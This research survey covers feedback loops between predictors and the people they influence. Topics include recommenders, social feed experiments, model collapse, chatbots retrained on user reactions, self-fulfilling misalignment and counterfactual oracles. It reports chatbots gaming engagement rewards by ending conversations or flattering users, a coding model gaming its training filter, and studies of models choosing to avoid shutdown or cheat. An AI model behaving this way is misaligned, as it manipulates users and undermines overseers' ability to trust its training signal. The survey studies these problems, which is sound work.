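In the simplest example, a service has to choose one setting for two groups, whose ideal settings are −1 and 1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, and the share who stay each round is e^(−loss). Retraining sets the service to the average ideal of its current users. If the groups are equal in size and gain equal numbers of new users, the setting is 0. Both groups then have a loss of 1, so 37% of each stays every round.

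This fair fixed point is repelling. If the second group is slightly larger, the setting moves towards 1, that group's loss falls, and more of its members stay. A small imbalance grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 10%, each round. As the setting approaches 1, the second group's loss approaches 0. The first group's loss approaches 4, and only about 2% of its members stay from one round to the next. The average loss among the service's users falls from 1 towards 0, so a developer who watches only that number will see steady improvement.

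Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier for two groups that began with 1,000 users each. One rule could serve both groups well, but random differences in accuracy were enough to upset the balance between them. In most runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of ordinary training.

Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets to see how real people might react, varying the share in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Paid online workers copied out ten tweets, in either African-American or Standard American English, with help from one of the systems. They then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how each group of users would grow or shrink over time. With ordinary training, retention in the African-American English group was about 70%, and median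 satisfaction was 3.7 out of 5. A training method that gives more weight to users with high losses raised these figures to 85% and 4.0, but made results slightly worse for the other group.

Hashimoto and colleagues collected workers' real reactions to autocomplete but simulated the feedback loop. They also assigned dialects to the workers, so someone copying tweets in African-American English might not have spoken it.

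Competition between services can make this route less harmful. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study users who move towards services that predict better for them, while each service retrains on its current users. The total loss over all users and services never rises, even though nobody plans ahead. Apart from some fragile exceptions, every stable state has each group of users on a single service. Dean and colleagues conclude that myopic retraining leads to better outcomes with several learners than with one.

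However, a stable state can still be much worse than the best one. In a version of one of their examples, two services serve three groups, which make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users and have ideal settings of 0, 1 and 5. In the best arrangement, one service chooses 0.5 for the two large groups and the other chooses 5 for the small one, and the average loss is 0.225. But the services can also settle at 0 and about 1.73, with the small group sharing the second service with one of the large groups. The average loss is then 1.31, and the small group's loss is 10.7. This state is stable because no group would do better by switching and neither service could do better on its current users.

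In Dean and colleagues' simulations with 50 groups, total loss fell as more services joined, although some groups ended up worse off. These results are encouraging for markets where people can easily switch services. A platform that people use because everyone else does is probably more like the single service in Hashimoto's model.

### Experiments on real feeds

Several large experiments have tested whether feed algorithms polarise people. Most measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than towards the other. A common measure is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 to 100.

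During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of randomly chosen users. Separate experiments restored a chronological feed, reduced reshared posts, and ranked like-minded sources lower, but none of them affected polarisation, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, also reports that showing Facebook users less from like-minded sources did not produce the predicted reduction in polarised or extreme attitudes. Research on YouTube and Google Search has also found little evidence of filter bubbles, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

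Experiments that targeted particular kinds of post have had larger effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment on X that used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. Moving them up increased affective polarisation, and moving them down reduced it. Stray and colleagues report that the reduction was 2.1 degrees on the feeling thermometer after ten days.

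Stray and colleagues then ran a longer test around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings for six months. Some of the rankings favoured posts likely to appeal across party lines, and one added news from a range of reliable outlets. Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. The gap in the US has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

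The effect is small, and only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly. The new rankings did not detectably change well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. A less polarising feed therefore need not greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform.

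Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm on 4,965 US users for seven weeks in 2023. They randomly assigned people to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed. Among these users, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching the algorithm off for existing users had no significant effect on their political attitudes.

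Neither switch significantly changed partisanship or affective polarisation. The estimates were close to zero and fairly precise, so an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would probably have been detected.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects. People who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative political activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts, a rise of 60%. People who switched the algorithm off kept the accounts they already followed. So an algorithm may have a lasting effect that researchers can't detect by turning it off, which could also explain the null results at Meta.

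This is the best field evidence for a loop with a memory, although it has other possible explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had kept the default, and Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but not for traits such as a desire for control. Their results also don't look much like the drift in Jiang's model, in which different users move to different extremes. X's algorithm showed more conservative content to both Democrats and Republicans, and the attitudes that changed moved in the same direction. The platform's choices may explain this as much as a loop between predictions and clicks does.

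### What short experiments can miss

These experiments do count against a fast, strong version of the loop. In the example, about 430 showings raised the user's click rate from 62% to 95%. Someone who sees ten posts a day on the topic would reach 95% in about six weeks. If political attitudes responded to feeds that strongly, a seven-week experiment should find large changes among people who had not already reached an extreme.

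A slow loop is much harder to rule out. Suppose an algorithm increases polarisation by 0.01 standard deviations in the first week, and that effect grows by 5% a week. After another seven weeks it would be 0.014, which is too small for any of these experiments to detect or to distinguish from a constant 0.01. After two years at that rate, it would be 1.6. The six-month study is somewhat reassuring, because people seem to adjust to changes in a platform over about three months. Stray and colleagues therefore suspect that the effects they measured had already levelled off.

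Most participants had also been using these platforms before the experiments began. If a feed had already changed someone's tastes, a few weeks with a different feed would show only whether the change was easy to reverse. People who had quit because the platforms served them so badly could not take part. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, admitted only people who used X at least several times a month.

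An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people also leaves most of the wider feedback loop unchanged, because their friends see the same feeds as before and writers have no reason to change what they post. *Opinion dynamics* points out that feed algorithms change how people interact, as well as affecting them individually. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if whole platforms adopted them, partly because creators would then have an incentive to make different content. By the same reasoning, experiments on individual users could underestimate the harm from an existing algorithm.

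A better test would follow new users from their first day and assign whole communities to separate recommenders, each retrained only on its own community's clicks. It would probably have to run for years, and researchers would need the platform's cooperation, since a platform can change its algorithm without telling them.

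## Language models trained on a world they have shaped

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing items, a language model produces new text. People copy that text into letters, articles and code, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models. Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts recorded text, whatever its source, so the learner is influence-blind. If the text becomes more uniform, it becomes easier to predict.

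Suppose 60% of job applicants end their letters with one stock phrase and the rest use another. A model trained on these letters would learn the 60–40 split. Developers can run the model at a low "temperature", which makes likely words even likelier. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of the first phrase, from 1.5 to 2.25, so the model uses it in 69% of letters. If applicants send these letters unchanged and the next model trains only on them, the share rises to 84%, and then to 96% in the next round. The expected loss on this choice falls from 0.97 bits to 0.23, which a developer would see as better prediction. If the other phrase had started at 60%, it would have become the dominant one instead.

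This process does little harm if it only makes letters end the same way, but it would matter more if the text that disappeared described a rare symptom or an unpopular but correct opinion.

Feedback can reach a language model in three ways. Developers may train it on text that earlier models wrote. Models may change how users write or think, and so influence even the text that users write by themselves. Developers may update a deployed model based on its users' reactions.

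### Training on model-written text

The best-known result is from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on a standard collection of text, then had it write a continuation for every 64-token block in that collection. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process for several generations. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has for each next word. Training on the real text lowered it from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained on none of the original text, did 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the degradation was minor.

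The later models produced more of the text that the first model would have assigned high probability to. They also produced a long tail of text that the first model would never have written, because each generation learned its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts about language. In collapse, therefore, models lose variety and also accumulate errors.

Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to limited samples, limited models and imperfect training procedures. Limited samples alone are enough to cause it. If a phrase appears in one document in 1,000, a fresh sample of 1,000 documents will miss it about 37% of the time, and once it is missing, no later generation can recover it. They show that if each generation learns only from a fixed number of samples from the last one, only one possibility eventually remains. The chance that a given possibility is the one that remains equals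 its share of the original text.

A model that trains only on its own text has the response map f(p) = p, so every mixture of phrases is a fixed point and the model moves between them only by chance. This drift is slow when samples are large. With 1,000 documents per generation, a choice between two phrases takes about 690 generations to lose half its expected variance. The decline in the experiment was much faster, possibly in part because the researchers generated text with beam search, which favours probable continuations.

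Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not normally throw away old data. The researchers trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. When the new data replaced the old, the error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next, but when the new data was added to the old, the error stayed the same or fell.

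Accumulation also enlarges the training set, so a control experiment used a set that grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's text. Performance still degraded, though more slowly, which means the benefit of accumulation doesn't come from the amount of data alone.

Their analysis of simple linear models helps explain the difference. When new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When new data are added to the old, each generation's data make up a smaller share of the pool, and the error that generation i adds is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded.

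A model can still get worse when its error is bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. In the language experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. Accumulation kept the language models close to their first dataset, but that dataset may itself have differed from human writing.

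### How much fresh human text is enough

Hardt's general theorem is that retraining tends to recover whatever part of the data the model does not control. Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models, where that part is fresh human text. If each new training set mixes human text with text from the current model, and the model learns the mixture exactly, each round multiplies the gap between the model and human writing by the model-written share. With 10% fresh text, that share is 90%, so less than a tenth of the original gap remains after 22 rounds.

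The gap can still close if the share of fresh text shrinks over time, provided the shares add up to infinity. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, and the influence of the starting model fades. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. With no fresh text, the gap never changes.

Keeping old data slows this recovery. If developers keep everything and add constant amounts of human and model text each round, the gap after t rounds eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−s), where s is the share of each addition that is fresh human text. With a fresh share of 10%, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Accumulation protects a model from collapse, but it also preserves the biases of the earliest models. Hardt's calculation leaves out sampling error, the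 main problem that accumulation solves, so developers have to weigh that benefit against the slower recovery.

The calculation also assumes that a model's output matches what it has learned. In the example of the letters, the low temperature breaks this assumption. Suppose half of each training set consists of fresh human letters, in which the first phrase still has a 60% share. The response map is then

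f(p) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

The loop's only fixed point is 75%. The human letters keep the share from rising to 100%, but it still settles 15 percentage points above the share in letters people would write by themselves.

Above all, Hardt assumes that human writing stays the same. If applicants start to imitate the letters they read, the share among human-written letters will also rise from 60%. A developer who removed every model-written letter from the training data would then still be training on human letters that the model had influenced.

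### When users change what they write and believe

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, cite experiments in which groups of people who worked with language models produced less varied ideas or ended up with less varied opinions. They object that this evidence comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, and that most studies look only at the effect of AI on people. Such experiments can measure how much a model changes its users' ideas and opinions, but whether the feedback loop amplifies that change also depends on how much those users' words affect the next model.

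They hypothesize that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. In their mathematical model, a group of people and an AI all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy observations and tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and broadcasts the result, which people use to update their estimates. People mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already includes what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice, report their inflated confidence back to the AI, and then count the same evidence again.

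The outcome depends on the number of people n, the weight λ₁ that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and the weight λ₂ that each person gives to the AI's. Everyone converges to the truth if nλ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but the probability of this is zero if nλ₁λ₂ is above 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is 1, so evidence that goes round the loop returns with its original weight. With both weights at 0.11, it returns with 1.21 times that weight. After 20 trips, the earliest evidence counts about 45 times as much as a new observation. The group becomes extremely confident in an estimate that depends mostly on its first few observations, and later evidence can't correct it.

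In a group of 100 people, each person needs to give the AI only about a tenth of the trust they give themselves to cross the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member less weight as a group grows. People also check facts, and models can learn from sources other than their users, such as problems with verifiable answers. The proof assumes that nobody ever learns to discount beliefs that are echoed back to them, which is a strong assumption over infinitely many rounds, though perhaps not over the first few years of using chatbots.

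They also simulated the loop in text, using 100 agents, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. An "authority", played by the same model, read all their opinions and broadcast a summary, and the agents then revised their views. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. In one run on how people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started with a mean of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and were around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The agents never received new evidence, and their instructions specified how much to trust the authority, so their agreement is not surprising. Their convergence on an extreme view rather than a moderate one is more interesting, but it may reflect how this particular model summarises and revises opinions.

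The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They removed messages that looked automated, extracted the concepts users mentioned, and measured how varied these were. In their main test, which covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

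They also checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on users should change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on that date would suggest that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users, to check whether a change in who was using the site explained the result. All six measures of variety pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant.

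Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Besides being trained on more recent human text, a new version of a model may, for example, be better at some tasks or have a different style, and either could change what people ask. The drops are therefore weak evidence for a full loop, in which users' earlier words shaped the model and the model then narrowed what they wrote later.

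### Models updated from users' reactions

A feedback loop can run much faster if developers train on reactions to a deployed model. This is still unusual. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the prevailing practice as training on human annotations or simulated environments and leaving experience from deployment unused. But there are already several exceptions.

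The programming tools made by the company Cursor have the fastest retraining cycles. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version of their coding model as often as every five hours, using rewards based on users' responses to the current one. In a live comparison, this method increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. Cursor's code-completion tool, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day and has a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, according to a case study by ZenML. Tab learned to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher proportion of those it showed.

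When Tab doesn't show a suggestion, it gets no data on whether the user would have accepted one. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* includes an experiment on a similar loop, in which a program that routes questions to language models determines which answers it can be trained on.

Meta has used users' reactions to train social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters. Meta released eight of them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between August 2024 and April 2025. The main reward came from paid annotators' preferences, but Meta also used predictions of whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples. Seven of the eight released versions increased engagement in seven-day tests, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged.

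In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users would give a Meta AI chatbot reply a heart emoji, which only about 0.1% of replies receive. They then rewarded the chatbot for replies that this model rated likely to get a heart, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a moderate weight on the heart reward increased hearts by 9.7%, and a heavier weight increased them by 28%. The chatbot became more positive and "bubbly", and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

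Training rewards these systems' replies for the reactions they cause, so the systems are not influence-blind. People often give hearts at the end of a conversation, for example. The version with the heavier weight started to end conversations unnecessarily, and over-optimised models added repetitive, loving goodbyes. The model had learned to bring about the moment when people tend to give hearts.

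Rewarding single replies also does not ensure that the whole process is myopic. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Nie and colleagues judged each version by a week of engagement. Both teams' choices favoured effects that last much longer than one reply, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

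Developers have measured drift in the models' behaviour. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to another program, and Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, so its rate of editing fell steeply until the developers changed the reward. The twelfth version of Meta's model used far more emoji, and a reward model scored it unusually highly on user traffic, but real engagement barely rose on one measure and fell by 2.9% on the other.

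Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such failures easier to catch, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate them for long. This seems right when users have a fixed standard, such as working code, but it is less reassuring for a chatbot whose users may come to like what it does. If users had come to like the extra emoji, engagement would have risen and the developers would have had less reason to see a problem.

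These measurements do not show whether users change in this way. If earlier releases have made users fonder of flattery, both groups in a seven-day test will already have that preference, so comparing them will not reveal the change. Short experiments on social media feeds have the same limitation. Detecting the change would require keeping some randomly chosen users on an old version for months.

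### Writing about misaligned AI

In another proposed loop, a model fulfils people's predictions about AI. Training data contain many stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A model that learns from these how AI assistants behave might behave the same way when it acts as one. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training text about AI affects a model's behavior. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with hostile fictional machines. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The systems behaved badly in one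 model's documents and well in the other's. All four models then answered two sets of questions that offered a safe action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents described situations similar to those in the first set but not the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
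| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affected these answers, but the good examples had much more effect than the bad ones. The extra stories of misbehaviour made no difference in situations they did not cover. After the models were trained further as assistants, the one trained on these stories even made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the good examples still had an advantage after this further training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

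OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports weaker effects in a larger test. OpenAI trained versions of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, about either good or bad AI, and then used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The two versions differed in the expected direction on the multiple-choice questions, but by less than the smaller models did. In more realistic conversations they mostly behaved alike, and on one benchmark the version trained on documents about bad AI behaved better. On agentic tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of misalignment may make the subject more salient and so help the model learn good behaviour later.

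*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment as the clearest example of the harmful effect. Researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying either that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks or that it never does. The version trained on the first set cheated more, but further training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the difference. The AI Futures Project concludes that later training matters more than background text. It has a stake in this conclusion because it publishes scenarios about misaligned AI, and Tice and colleagues based some of their test questions on one of them. A reader cautioned in a comment on the post that a model may fall back on characters from its early training in situations that later training never covered.

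All these experiments test how text affects behaviour, not the reverse. The researchers chose the documents in advance, so nothing the models did could change them. To form a loop, a model's behaviour would also have to affect what people write about AI, and a later model would have to be trained on that writing. This could plausibly happen. Tice and colleagues note that web text already includes technical papers about real models that cheat or scheme, so one generation's misbehaviour can become training data for the next.

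The results suggest that this route is weak. Adding about 5 billion tokens of bad examples, roughly the length of 40,000 long books, raised misaligned choices by at most six percentage points. The loop would sustain itself at that strength only if those six points of extra misbehaviour led people to write another 5 billion tokens of bad examples that entered the next model's training data. If the effect depends on the share of bad examples in the training text, a larger model would require far more of them. Llama 3, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Text that developers add late in training has more effect per token, so a small collection of incident reports could matter more than this estimate implies. But people also write about misbehaviour to correct it. If a report leads developers to train the problem away, the feedback is self-negating, and more writing about misaligned AI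 could reduce misalignment.

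## Ways to avoid bad fixed points

The argument that myopia does not guarantee a benign outcome depends on all five of its premises, so developers only have to make one of them false. They can keep the learner's influence out of its training data, change which fixed point training converges to, or give the learner a reason to prefer some outcomes to others. The last option brings back the influence-seeking that myopia is supposed to prevent.

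### Learning from answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which learns only from answers that nobody has read. After the oracle answers a question, a random device occasionally hides the answer, an event they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.

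The oracle's reward is I × S, where S is the score and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by stating the average outcome in the cases where nobody reads its answer. In those cases the response map is flat, so only one answer is accurate. A score-maximiser gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

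Armstrong tested this in the same simulation in which the "deluded" oracle ended up predicting 4 or −5. Each round had a 10% chance of erasure, which replaced the published prediction with 0. The outcome after a prediction of 0 averages 1, and the oracle, updating only on erased rounds, soon converged to 1. It had no incentive to make the cheating prediction near 2.5, which works only if somebody reads it. But publishing a prediction of 1 leads to an average outcome of 2, so the oracle was wrong in the rounds when people used its prediction.

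Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero in rounds where the prediction was erased before anyone read it, but not in rounds where people read it. For example, a company that would earn 6 without a forecast gets a forecast of 6, but earns 7.8 when people read it. An influence-blind learner trained on published forecasts would settle on a forecast of 10.5, which would be exactly right.

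*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, which is not the world its readers are in. This is a serious problem for an investor, but it matters less for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because somebody acts on them. For that purpose, a system should predict what would happen without a warning.

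Erasures also have practical drawbacks. Users lose some of their answers, and if one answer in ten is erased, the oracle needs ten times as many questions to get the same amount of training data. The automatic system must also be able to check the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in an imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so users never lose an answer. The oracle's accuracy then presumably depends on how well it can model what people would do without an answer.

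The design can also fail if there are several oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first may anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The same thing can happen by accident if different groups run their own oracles. Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company that would earn 6, each with its own 10% chance of an erasure, and investors read whichever forecast is public. When one forecast is hidden, the other is still public 90% of the time. If both oracles predict p, each learns from an average profit of

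0.9 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6p) + 0.1 × 6

and both settle at about 9.5, most of the way to the self-fulfilling 10.5.

If the response map has several fixed points, the starting values matter again. Suppose the committee of three has a 20% chance of meeting when nobody publishes a forecast. Two oracles will settle at about 89% if both start at 70%, but at about 2% if both start at 50%. Sharing one random device would solve the problem because both forecasts would disappear at the same time, but every group with an influential oracle would have to agree to it.

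### Asking about a world without predictors

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a way to get similar answers from a language model without changing its training. The user describes a situation in which nobody sees the model's prediction, and asks what happens next.

If a good predictor is asked to assume that people will ignore its output, it will also infer why they do. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that a deceptive AI has already taken over, and its output would then describe that world. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people could commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. The user would then ask the model to assume that this number came up.

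That gives the model an innocent explanation, but it may not be convincing. Suppose the number comes up once in 1,000 draws, and the model initially assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to a deceptive AI having rigged the generator to produce it every time. Once the model assumes that the number came up, the chance of rigging rises to about 9%. If people instead ignored one prediction in ten, the chance would rise to only about 0.1%, but they would lose far more predictions. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that people in the predicted world might take the unlikely number as evidence that they are in a simulation, and behave differently.

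Hubinger and colleagues are more worried that other AI systems might still act on guesses about a model's output even if nobody reads it. They therefore think the imagined world must contain no powerful AI. They are generally pessimistic about asking a model to assume that people ignore its output, and only somewhat more hopeful about removing the other predictors.

Another proposal is to ask the model only about the past, which its predictions cannot change. The user could ask about the period between the end of the training data and the model's creation, or about a past that differs from what happened. An altered past could rule out other AIs and cover a much longer period, but the model might be unable to set aside what it knows. It might also take its own existence as given and predict worlds that lead to its creation.

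All of these methods are meant for a model that reasons about the effects of its own answers. They help much less with a forecaster that reaches a fixed point through retraining, because its training data already includes the effects of its earlier forecasts.

### Penalties and starting points

Developers who cannot remove the feedback may still be able to change where it leads. One method is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training formula, usually to stop a model from fitting noise. Hardt uses a penalty on large predictions to control feedback instead. If the average outcome is αf* + βh, where f* is the stable signal and h the current prediction, adding δ times the squared prediction to the loss changes the next prediction to

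(αf* + βh)/(1 + δ)

Retraining now settles whenever β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and it settles at αf*/(1 + δ − β).

Suppose a video platform has α = 1 and β = 1.5. Without a penalty, the only fixed point is −2f*, which would rank the videos in reverse order of quality. This fixed point is repelling, so the platform's predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 1, retraining converges to 2f*, which ranks the videos correctly. The predictions are then half the true watch times, since a prediction of 2f* leads to an outcome of 4f*. Hardt's method is therefore better suited to a platform that needs a ranking than to a bank that needs an accurate probability.

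A platform that needs only a ranking can instead rescale its predictions to a constant overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the signal's direction no matter how strong the positive feedback is, unless the initial predictions point exactly opposite to the signal. If feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal shrinks by at least 10% each round.

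A penalty can also help when feedback is unequal. In the earlier example, a video with a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.5 ranked below one with a signal of 0.5 and feedback of 0.9. With a penalty, the two predictions settle at 1/(0.5 + δ) and 0.5/(0.1 + δ), so any δ above 0.3 puts the better video first. But the developer has to know roughly how unequal the feedback is to choose δ.

These results assume that the response to the forecast is close to linear. The committee's response is not, and the choice of penalty determines whether it keeps meeting, regardless of whether the meetings are worthwhile. Penalising the squared forecast with any δ above 0.125 leaves 0 as the only fixed point, so the committee will eventually stop meeting even if the forecaster starts at 99%. Penalising the squared distance from 100% instead would make the committee always meet.

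Choosing a good starting point also requires somebody to know where the threshold is and which side of it is better, but it does not make the forecast less accurate. A newspaper that begins well below 60% will settle on the 10% forecast of a bank run, as long as chance does not push it over the threshold. A forecaster who announces the share of past meetings that were held can guard against bad luck by starting with an invented record of 90 meetings held and 10 cancelled. It would then take 80 more cancellations than meetings to bring the forecast down to 50%.

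### Leaving the oracle nothing to choose

Another approach is to design the question so that it has only one correct answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* describes a method meant to remove the oracle's choice between self-fulfilling answers, but not the influence of its forecasts on people. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number. A reader might adopt any smaller set from the report, including the empty set, and each choice would result in some probability of the event. The report must contain exactly these resulting probabilities, and the oracle gives the smallest set that meets this condition. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that such a set exists.

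The paper's example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced, although 80% is a repelling fixed point. Suppose the startup has a 40% chance if the oracle declines to answer. In the paper's formula, announcing 40% leads to a 31% chance, announcing 31% leads to 23%, and so on down to 10%. If announcing a range never leads to a chance outside those that announcing its individual values would produce, an oracle that must report an interval would answer 10% to 40%.

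A fixed rule determines this answer, so the oracle cannot favour predictable worlds. But the founder may be no better off. However she interprets the interval, her chance of success stays at or below 40%, although announcing 90% would have made 90% true. The paper describes a variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer. Here it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which includes the good outcome but is much less useful as a forecast.

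The oracle must also estimate what would happen after reports it never makes. The paper leaves open how the oracle could learn this when it sees only the outcome that follows the report it does make.

Rubi and Johannes note that a consequence-blind oracle also has only one valid prediction, because it chooses its answer as if the rest of the world would be the same whatever it answered. Retraining could still lead such an oracle to a bad fixed point.

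### Steering towards good outcomes

The most direct remedy is to give the learner a reason to leave a bad fixed point. *Outside the Echo Chamber* proposes minimising performative risk in two stages. The developer first estimates how the data respond to different models, then chooses the model that should do best given that response. The trader whose bets shrank to zero could use this method by placing a few bets of different sizes to learn that each unit bet moves the price by 0.75. The trader would then choose the largest possible bet, because it is the most profitable.

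This calculation is easiest if the performative risk is convex. The risk then has a single valley, so a search that keeps reducing it finds the best model. Under an extra condition on how the data respond, the paper proves that the risk is convex if influence is at most half the limit below which retraining must settle. For some simple responses, such as turnout falling in proportion to the forecast election margin, the risk can be convex however strong the influence is.

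Lower performative risk can still be bad for people, as with the forecaster that would announce a 0% chance of a ceasefire. If the developer adds people's interests to the objective, the weights matter a great deal. In the example of the school forecast, where the chance of passing is 0.2 + 0.5p, suppose a score-maximiser receives a bonus of w whenever the pupil passes. Its expected penalty is

0.2 + 0.1p − w(0.2 + 0.5p)

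If the weight w is 0.19, the predictor announces 0% and the pupil has a 20% chance of passing. If w is 0.21, it announces 100% and the pupil has a 70% chance. A small error in w can therefore switch the announcement between 0% and 100%, and neither announcement matches the pupil's actual chance of passing.

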